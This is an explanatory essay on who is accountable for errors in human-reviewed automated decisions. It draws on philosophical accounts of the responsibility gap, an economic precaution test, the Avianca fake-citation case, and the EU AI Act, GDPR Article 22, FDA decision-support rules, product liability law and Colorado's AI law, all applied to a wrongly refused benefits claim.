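Once a system is too complex to explain to its users, accountability for outcomes moves to its developers, who can still limit what it does. They can freeze it at a satisfactory level of accuracy or choose a simpler method. Grote and colleagues cite Jain's study of teams that built conversation software for Amazon's Alexa. Most used heavily scripted rules instead of language models, which helped them keep conversations socially acceptable.

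Even developers can't fully understand or predict the results of networks that keep learning. They can test the system intensively, monitor it and restrict the cases it handles. But if senior managers push them to build something they can't control, Grote and colleagues hold those managers accountable for both the system and its outcomes.

Senior managers in the organisation using the system act for the owner and also have duties at every level. They must give reviewers real authority over simple systems, prevent misuse of the limited control users keep over more complex ones, and support monitoring of systems that keep learning.

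Under the scheme proposed by Grote and colleagues, reviewers answer most for simple systems and least for complex ones. This is nearly the reverse of the assumption Challen reported in medicine, where clinicians were expected to answer for a learned system's errors. The two positions are compatible because Challen described an expectation, while Grote and colleagues argue for what should happen. If both are right, medicine has a serious problem, because clinicians are expected to answer for errors they can't control.

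A learned model simple enough to explain also belongs in the first row of the scheme, alongside written rules, but a rule-based system as large as XCON may be as hard for its users to understand as a neural network.

The theory is still untested, and it doesn't specify how much control is enough. Grote and colleagues want developers, users and managers to negotiate who controls what and to revisit the agreement as the system changes. They concede that powerful parties often gain from negotiations at the expense of weaker ones. They hope everyone will come to share a norm of accountability, which seems optimistic when one party is a caseworker and another is their employer. The theory covers people like the cleaner, whose claims the system affects, only indirectly.

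### Giving up control

If accountability follows control, an owner might escape accountability by giving up control. The office could buy a model that nobody can inspect, give caseworkers too little time to read files, and then say that nobody there could have prevented the cleaner's refusal.

Designing a system that people cannot properly control is a choice, and someone can be held responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash but is still to blame for having driven. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, applies similar reasoning to AI. When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong would mainly hold responsible those who voluntarily caused the lack of control and expected to benefit personally from it. Gong thinks that, in theory, every such case includes at least one such person.

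A company director who cuts reviewing time to earn a bonus fits both conditions. A public official who does the same to meet a budget may gain nothing personally, and a hospital may adopt a tool because it saves lives, even though the hospital can't fully understand it. Requiring personal benefit would excuse some people who made bad choices for unselfish reasons, so it seems better to say that benefit increases responsibility than to make it a condition of responsibility.

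Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also base responsibility on what people could have done earlier. They describe a research leader whose AI agent answers email, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, so she sets rules before it starts, decides which messages it must refer to her, and later inspects the logs and improves the rules. They argue that she must answer for what the agent does, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

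For the benefits office, this means that responsibility depends both on who had control on the day of the refusal and on who chose the model, the threshold and the caseload months before. The people who made those earlier choices will sometimes be able to justify them, because giving a machine more freedom can be sensible if it makes far fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

### The responsibility gap

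Matthias argues that the usual rules for assigning responsibility for what a machine does fail when the machine learns. Normally, the manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But if a machine changes its own rules during use, no manual can describe exactly what it will do.

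One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had adapted to the building since its installation. It also learned by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias argues that if nobody had enough control over the lift, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it did. He calls this the responsibility gap, and thinks society must either accept it or stop using these machines. He doesn't consider stopping realistic.

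Matthias considers human review as a way to close the gap for a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects it in a footnote because the program exists for places where no such expert is available, and adds that if every machine could have a controlling expert, nobody would need the machine. This goes too far as a general rule, since checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. But his objection has some merit for the benefits office. The software saves little work if caseworkers must decide every claim again from the full file, and caseworkers who approve claims unread don't supply the control that the machine lacks.

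The refusal of the cleaner's claim isn't an example of the responsibility gap, because the model stays the same between retrainings, an engineer chose to record pay by calendar month, and a department head knew about the problem. A better example would be a claimant with very unusual circumstances whose claim is mistakenly refused, where perhaps nobody is to blame because the office had tested the model carefully, audited it regularly and read the full file.

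Harm that nobody is blamed for can also occur without learned systems. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Unlike the technician, an owner that processes thousands of claims can predict roughly how many unlucky cases there will be and set money aside for them.

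### Denying the gap, or filling it

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich argued that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can have enough control to be responsible for the harm it causes. The same argument could apply to a director who deploys a scoring model, although a director who knows little about the model has only weak control.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, and perhaps an apology. Kiener concludes that people must answer for harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even when they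 did nothing wrong.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road, and Dan fits tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

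If Kiener is right, dividing responsibility into percentages makes sense for causes and payments but not for the duty to explain. Suppose Douer and Meyer's formula assigns a caseworker 8 per cent of the causal responsibility for a set of decisions. The caseworker still has to answer when asked. But Kiener allows that a larger contribution can create a stronger duty to answer, so the cleaner might reasonably go to the office first.

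The objection to Kiener is that he closes only part of the responsibility gap Matthias described, because people who did their best may have to explain themselves but are not to blame. Kiener also recognises that dealing with so many responsible people is a practical problem. The cleaner could receive sincere explanations from a dozen people and still not get the benefit.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose closing the gap by having a military or political leader of high enough rank accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for everything a robot does. But blame normally requires fault, and agreeing to take the blame does not put someone at fault. An advance agreement is better suited to settling who must explain errors and pay for them. Rank also matters, because a contract that made caseworkers accept responsibility for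 every recommendation they approved would apply the same method to the people least able to refuse.

It may help to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic gaps and misalignments of control, as *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes. If the office can't find out who decided to record pay by month, it needs better records. If the person who sets the threshold knows nothing about benefits law, the office needs to give that job to someone else.

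Ryan and colleagues cite Munch's argument that a gap in responsibility can be welcome because it spares individuals from unfair blame. They reply that an organisation needs to know who was supposed to do what to learn from accidents, and that this knowledge can also protect operators and engineers from unfair blame.

### The economic test

Economists and lawyers often ask a different question, which is who should have taken precautions. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

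B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi added that liability should rest with whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases, and each has a 1 per cent chance of an error that costs somebody $1,000. The expected loss is $1 million. If a reviewer can catch these errors by checking every case at $2 each, the checks cost $200,000 and are worth making. But if the owner can remove the same errors with a single $50,000 repair, the owner should make the repair instead. After that, the reviewer has no reason to spend $2 looking for errors that no longer occur.

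The owner may first have to find the fault, and could spend up to $150,000 on the search without paying more than the checks would cost. A repair on this scale is possible only if the errors have a common cause, which is less certain with a learned system than with a rule.

Reviewers also miss some errors. A $2 check saves the full $10 only if reviewers catch every error, and it breaks even if they catch 20 per cent. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent, and at that rate the check would save only $1.36. A thorough check that takes fifteen minutes costs $7.50 at $30 an hour, so it's worth making only if it catches at least 75 per cent of errors.

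In a more realistic case, the repair removes 40 per cent of the errors and reviewers catch 40 per cent of whatever remains:

| Precaution | Cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Checks only | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| Repair only | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 |
| Repair and checks | $250,000 | $360,000 | $610,000 |

The cheapest outcome here requires the owner to make the repair and pay for the checks, and the reviewers to carry out the checks properly.

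Htin uses this reasoning to argue that developers are negligent if they sell systems that users can't reasonably supervise. Making a system understandable once, during training, should cost less than having every customer work around its opacity. Htin also warns that if nobody knows what a reasonable reviewer would have done, courts may infer from the harm alone that somebody failed to take a precaution.

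The test requires figures that an office may not have, and it treats $1,000 as the same loss for everyone, although losing that much could mean eviction for the cleaner. It also identifies who should have acted, but that person doesn't always deserve blame. Someone who never learned about a cheap repair may be the right person to make it in future without being at fault for not making it earlier.

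### Three kinds of human involvement

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, think that much of the confusion comes from calling very different arrangements by the same name. They model a reviewed decision as a computer that can consult an outside source, in this case a person. The important factor is how often the computer asks a question whose answer could change the result.

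In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the process but can't otherwise change its output, as when a navigation system offers one route for the driver to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, the machine asks one question at the end, and the person's answer is the result, as when the driver picks from several routes. In an involved interaction, the machine asks repeatedly and uses each answer in its next steps. For example, the driver and the system might settle the departure time, the stops and the type of road together.

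(The mathematical names for these are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.)

The distinction depends partly on human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish just over a million routes. In theory, a system could replace the questions with one menu listing every route, but no driver could use a menu that long.

A caseworker who can change "refuse" to "pay" performs an endpoint action, but if the caseworker has no time to read anything, the arrangement works much like trivial monitoring. An involved version of the software might ask how often the cleaner is paid before calculating a monthly income, and that question would have prevented the wrongful refusal.

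Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for safety, but they claim that it has an unavoidable drawback. More questions and answers between the person and the machine make it easier to explain what went into a decision, but harder to tell which human or machine contribution caused a mistake. When the person only gives a single approval at the end, their contribution is clear, but the machine's reasoning remains hidden.

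The trade-off is probably avoidable. If the system records every question and answer, an investigator can often rerun the case with one answer changed to see whether the result changes. Chiodo and colleagues say that the effect of an answer may remain unknown even with records, which is a fair concern when changing one answer would have led to different questions later. Still, good records can make a decision easier to explain and responsibility easier to assign.

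A single approval can also mislead because it clearly shows who accepted the recommendation, but not whether that person could have known it was wrong. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against scapegoating the person, even when that person appears to have the final say.

### A lawyer, a radiologist and a caseworker

In 2023 two New York lawyers representing a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a reply that they were. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also held it against them that they had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether the cases existed. Courts have since penalised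 many other lawyers for the same mistake.

This is the easiest case for holding the reviewer responsible. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database without understanding language models. If a brief has twenty citations, each takes two minutes to check, and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, checking them all costs $200. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that a citation is invented, the expected fine is $250, before counting any harm to the client. The lawyer also had the control that Grote and colleagues require, at least over what went into the brief.

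Others may share the responsibility. The developer can reduce invented citations for all its users at once, and a firm can require a second person to check every filing. In 2025 the High Court in London said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent filings with invented citations, and that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had. If a partner gave a junior lawyer fifty briefs to check in one evening, the partner would bear much of the blame for any errors the junior missed.

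Suppose that software marks a scan as showing early cancer because of a pattern across thousands of pixels that is too faint for a human to see. Of every 100 scans it marks, 20 turn out to show cancer. The radiologist looks and finds nothing. Htin observes that verifying such a finding would take effectively infinite effort, so the radiologist can't be found negligent for failing to verify it under a test based on the cost of precautions. Htin also wants systems to highlight the data behind their output, but highlighting the pixels would show the radiologist where to look without making the pattern visible.

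The radiologist is still responsible for checking that the scan belongs to the right patient, explaining the uncertainty, and considering another test, such as a biopsy, that doesn't depend on the software. If the tool is meant to find what people can't see, the fact that the radiologist sees nothing is a poor reason to dismiss its warning. But the developer and the hospital have to establish how often the software is right, because they can test it on thousands of scans with known outcomes. If they have done this well and the patient agrees to a biopsy that finds no cancer, there may be nobody to blame. The hospital knew that 80 of every 100 patients the software marked would not have cancer, so it should be ready to explain why it thought the warnings were worth giving.

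The caseworker could check the cleaner's claim, given enough time. Suppose the office requires forty decisions a day and disciplines anyone who falls behind. The owner chose the quota and, if it has stored pay intervals, can prevent the error more easily with a single query. The economic test and the principle that accountability should follow control would then both support holding the owner responsible. Gong's argument would too, if managers benefited from the savings.

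A caseworker who had noticed months earlier that the system mishandled four-weekly pay and told nobody still bears some responsibility. Reporting it might take ten minutes and prevent dozens of wrongful refusals, so the caseworker would be the person who could start the repair with the least effort. If the caseworker did report it and the office did nothing, the office bears even more responsibility.

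If the ministry's budget cut made the quota necessary, as the director might argue, the ministry has to answer for the cut. But the director still chose to tell claimants that a caseworker reviews every decision.

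## What the law requires of owners and reviewers, and who pays for harm

Laws rarely make one person responsible for a reviewed decision. Some set conditions for running a system, such as giving reviewers the power to override it, while others determine who compensates the person harmed. An owner can have to pay compensation even after meeting every condition, and a reviewer who deserves blame may owe the victim nothing.

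### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. In the benefits office, the developer is the provider and the system owner is the deployer. An office that trains its own model is both.

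| In the benefits office | Term in the AI Act | Main duty concerning review |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | Provider | Build in or specify the means of oversight |
| The office | Deployer | Appoint suitable reviewers, support them and monitor the system |
| The caseworker | A person assigned to oversight | None under the articles on oversight |

A doctor in a one-person practice is both deployer and reviewer, so the Act does address that reviewer directly.

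The office with the rule-based system probably has none of these duties. Under the Act, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. Refusing everyone who earns more than €1,500 a month is such a rule. (An expert system as elaborate as XCON might count as AI, because the preamble includes some systems that reason from encoded knowledge.) Replacing the rule with a learned model therefore creates new duties for the developer and the owner, but none for the caseworker.

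The oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* classifies as high-risk some systems that control access to essential public and private services, such as credit scoring, and the Act's list specifically covers eligibility for public benefits. The Act makes an exception for preparatory work, but not for profiling people. The office's model probably doesn't qualify, even if it only prepares for a caseworker's decision, because estimating how likely a claimant is to be refused looks like profiling.

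*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in the means of oversight, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice seemed to mislead even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

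*Article 26* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". According to *Deployer obligations*, from Austria's communications regulator RTR, providers supply the tools for oversight and deployers then assign the people.

Neither article sets a minimum time for each case. A lawyer could argue that a caseworker with twelve minutes for a claim that needs fifteen lacks the necessary support. The office could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

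The deployer has other duties relevant to the cleaner's case. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant to the system's purpose. One month's pay is a poor input when the law averages income over a year. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system puts fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The department head who read two complaints about four-weekly pay and left the model running would have had to consider whether the complaints gave the office such a reason.

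Requiring an owner to provide oversight doesn't make the reviewer accountable for the system. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to take actions such as overriding an output, but it doesn't oblige them to catch every error. The regulator also directs its questions and fines at providers and deployers. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, although each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

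Reviewers can still have duties under other laws, since Article 26 leaves national employment and professional rules in place. An owner who complies fully also has a stronger moral case against a careless reviewer. For example, the office has a fair complaint if a trained caseworker has the payslips on the screen, enough time and real authority, but approves the refusal without looking.

### Feedback loops

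*Article 15* of the Act, also in the European Commission's edition, covers feedback contamination in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers, rather than caseworkers, must prevent "possibly biased outputs" from entering the system's later inputs, or make this as unlikely as they can.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness under Article 15 as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance and find legal shortcomings in the provisions. The wording on feedback loops is hard to apply to the benefits office. Its model stays fixed all year until the developer retrains it on stored outcomes, so the office could argue that the model doesn't "continue to learn". It is also unclear whether a mistake about four-weekly pay makes an output "biased". It does if the word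 covers any systematic error, but perhaps not if it means discrimination.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they will apply to systems like the benefits office's from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

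Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives August 2, 2030 as the final deadline for public authorities' systems. An office that starts using a model in 2026 and doesn't change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to comply with Article 26. It isn't clear whether retraining the model on another year of claims would count as a significant design change.

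A weaker duty is already in force for providers and deployers, who must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Until July, they had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An afternoon's course might now satisfy the duty, but caseworkers would still lack the three extra minutes they need for each claim.

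### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An owner might hope to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision.

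The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday says of the employers that use its software.

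In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22, because "decision" has a broad meaning that includes calculating a person's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so the decision was solely automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew strongly on it. The referring German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

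The judges worried that the law would have a gap if the bank alone were treated as making the decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its method, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't have the information. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as prohibited in principle if SCHUFA's customers, such as banks, give the score a determining role in granting credit. The CJEU left the German court to assess whether German law contains a valid exception.

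Suppose a benefits office buys scores from an outside agency and refuses nearly everyone with a high score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 applies to the agency even if caseworkers sign the refusals. The ruling doesn't make the caseworkers responsible for the score, because Article 22 places its duties on the organisation that controls the processing.

The law is less certain when the office runs its own model. The CJEU case involved three separate parties, and an office that both scores and decides can't say that somebody else holds the explanation. But under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities had already issued in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If a caseworker routinely applies the score without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts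 as solely automated.

It is hard to prove that a caseworker draws strongly on the score, because a careful caseworker can have the same approval rate as a careless one. The careful one doesn't draw strongly on it, because they would have made nearly all the same decisions without it. The CJEU didn't need to distinguish these situations, and it gave no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. Logs of which files caseworkers opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than the approval rate.

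Article 22 covers all automated processing, so it can apply to the €1,500 rule as well as to the learned model. The EU may amend Article 22, because the Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 as part of wider changes to the GDPR. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position on the package, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

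### Can the doctor check the basis of the advice?

American law regulates medical software partly according to whether a reviewer can check its recommendations. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four criteria for the exemption. The last is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

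Software that meets all four criteria is "non-device" decision support, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). If software fails any of them, the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require evidence from the developer that it is safe and effective. The exemption therefore relies mainly on doctors to check advice they can verify, and more on the developer and the FDA when doctors can't verify it.

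The amiodarone alert in Boston shows why rule-based tools pass more easily. It recommends a thyroid test because the patient takes amiodarone, which can damage the thyroid, and has had no recent test. A doctor can check each of these points in a minute or two. A learned model might instead combine a hundred measurements into a 34 per cent risk that the patient will deteriorate. Even if the developer explains how it trained and tested the model, the doctor can't work out whether 34 per cent is right for this patient.

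The test doesn't mention machine learning, though. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA applies the same test to rules engines, statistical models and generative AI. A learned model with five familiar inputs and published weights might pass when a system with thousands of interacting rules does not.

The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026, issuing *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. One National Law Review article lists what exempt software should explain in plain language, including its inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations. Another reports that the FDA will now consider how urgent the doctor's decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible.

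Considering urgency is an improvement, because a doctor with thirty seconds can't review much. But the criterion concerns the software's intended use, and a hospital can buy a tool that provides clear explanations and then give its doctors no time to read them. Developers also have a reason to emphasise the doctor's independence, since doing so can spare them an FDA review.

### Compensation for defective software

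The AI Act gives people harmed by a reviewed decision no right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives them one for some kinds of harm. The directive replaces a 1985 directive, treats software as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

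A person who is harmed normally claims against the manufacturer, which for software is the developer. An organisation that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer. So is one that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, which might include a hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data. Someone who only approves the software's output is not a manufacturer.

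Suppose a defect makes a hospital system recommend ten times the correct dose of a drug. A tired doctor approves it, and the patient is injured and is owed €200,000 in compensation. The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. After paying the patient, the manufacturer can seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. If a court holds the hospital 25 per cent responsible, the manufacturer would recover €50,000, but it carries the risk that the hospital can't pay.

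The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. Telling doctors to check every dose isn't a complete defence either, since a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe.

Under the directive, manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

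This narrows Matthias's responsibility gap for physical injuries, at least on who must pay compensation. If his learning lift had crushed someone's hand, the manufacturer could hardly have defended itself by arguing that the lift had learned to close its doors that way. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It therefore doesn't cover the harm in Matthias's example, where the lift made an executive miss a meeting, or most wrongful refusals by banks, employers and benefits offices.

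Defects in complex products are hard to prove, so the directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. What counts as a defect in a machine-learning system is still uncertain. If a developer announces that its model misses 2 per cent of tumours, one missed tumour doesn't show that the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

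In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

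The withdrawal changed less for reviewed decisions than one might expect, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases where a system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The Commission reasoned that the harm could then be traced to a human act as easily as if no AI had been involved. The caseworker's click can be traced that easily, but it is much harder to find the engineer who recorded pay by calendar month and prove that this was careless. The exclusion would have made the caseworker's conduct the easiest basis for a claim.

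### Colorado's division of fault

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* reports that the new law divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Developers are generally liable only for uses they intended or marketed.

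Suppose a landlord uses a tool that unlawfully screens out tenants with disabilities, and one of them wins $100,000. If the developer was 70 per cent at fault and the landlord 30 per cent, the developer's share is $70,000. The developer's share would be much smaller, perhaps nothing, if it had sold the tool only for scheduling repairs. There is no separate share for the employee who approved the rejection. The tenant would also have to sue under another law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the new one.

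Colorado's law applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision about a person. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or recommending. This test is easier to meet than the one in SCHUFA, where the score had a determining role. The law isn't limited to AI, so it could also cover a rule-based system.

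After a refusal, a person can ask for human review. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the developer must give the deployer instructions for carrying out the review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not defer to the system. But deployers have to offer review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". People can also correct inaccurate personal data, but not predictions or scores. If the cleaner lived in Colorado, they could correct a wrong pay figure but could not demand a correction to the score.

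The attorney general can seek fines of up to $20,000 per violation. A federal court order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement for a specified period, so companies will have to comply from January 1 without knowing when enforcement will begin.

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

American malpractice law asks whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given, and whether a failure to do so caused harm. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for a doctor who receives advice from AI. In simplified form, if the treatment harms the patient, the results are:

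| The AI recommends | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows the advice | No |
| Standard care | Rejects it and does something unusual | Yes |
| Unusual care | Follows the advice | Yes |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives standard care | No |

The AI's recommendation doesn't change the answers in this table. A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something better. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already think, and discourages them from following it when its recommendation is better than standard care. This could change if consulting AI becomes part of standard care, because a competent doctor would then need a good reason to ignore it. Some mock jurors already seem to think this way, since they were harsher on doctors who rejected an AI's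 advice.

When a doctor is liable for negligence, the hospital generally pays if it employs the doctor, whereas an independent doctor relies on their own insurance. A hospital can also be negligent itself if it buys an unsuitable tool or trains its staff badly.

Professional discipline is separate from compensation. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, recommended that doctors be held responsible for how they use AI. A licensing board can't suspend software, and neither the hospital nor the developer can take over a penalty the board imposes on a doctor.

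### Contracts that make users check

Software companies often use contracts to make users responsible for checking the software's output. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have required users to evaluate the accuracy of its output, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. The terms have also limited how much OpenAI owes a user if something goes wrong.

Software sellers were shifting responsibility to users before today's learned systems existed. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts in which American sellers of hospital software shifted liability to hospitals and clinicians, even for errors caused by faults the seller knew about. The sellers argued that trained clinicians should notice when electronic records or rule-based alerts were wrong. Challen later reported nearly the same assumption about AI in medicine.

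A clause like this can greatly change how a loss is divided between the parties that sign it. Suppose the benefits office pays a developer €40,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. A careless update causes 300 wrongful refusals, and each costs the office €900 in extra work and compensation. The office loses €270,000 and can recover at most €40,000 from the developer.

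The clause doesn't bind the claimants, who never signed it. They keep whatever rights they have against the office or the developer, and the contract determines only how those two share the cost. The Product Liability Directive and Colorado's law limit such clauses further. In Colorado, a developer or deployer can't use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discrimination involving these systems.

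A duty to check can also apply when reviewers have no practical way to check. If the developer knows that reviewers will have twelve minutes per claim and can't see the payslips, the clause will prevent few errors and will mainly shift their cost from the developer to the office. Under the cheapest-avoider test, the developer would pay if it could fix the error for less than the office would spend finding it.

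### The cleaner's claim under EU law

Suppose that in December 2026 the office refuses the cleaner's claim using a learned model from an outside developer. The benefit is worth €300 a month, and the cleaner wins an appeal after eight months, having paid €180 in loan interest in the meantime. Under ordinary benefits law the office owes €2,400 in arrears, whoever was at fault, and it would owe the same if the €1,500 rule had caused the refusal. The remaining questions are who pays the €180 and whether the cleaner is owed an explanation.

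The AI Act doesn't help much yet. The duties to appoint suitable reviewers and check the input data start in December 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2030 for this model. *Article 86* of the Act (European Commission edition) gives people a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a caseworker made the final decision. This would help the cleaner, since the office would have to give the explanation, and a caseworker couldn't end the matter by saying that the screen showed "refuse".

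The postponement didn't include Article 86, so the article appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The cleaner could argue that the Act's list already identifies benefits systems clearly enough for Article 86 to apply. The office could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. No court has settled the point.

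The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the €180 because it is a purely financial loss. The developer may also have put the model on the market before December 9, in which case the directive wouldn't apply. If the refusal had caused medically recognised depression, the cleaner could in principle claim against the developer of a newer model, but would need to show that a flawed benefits score makes a product unsafe.

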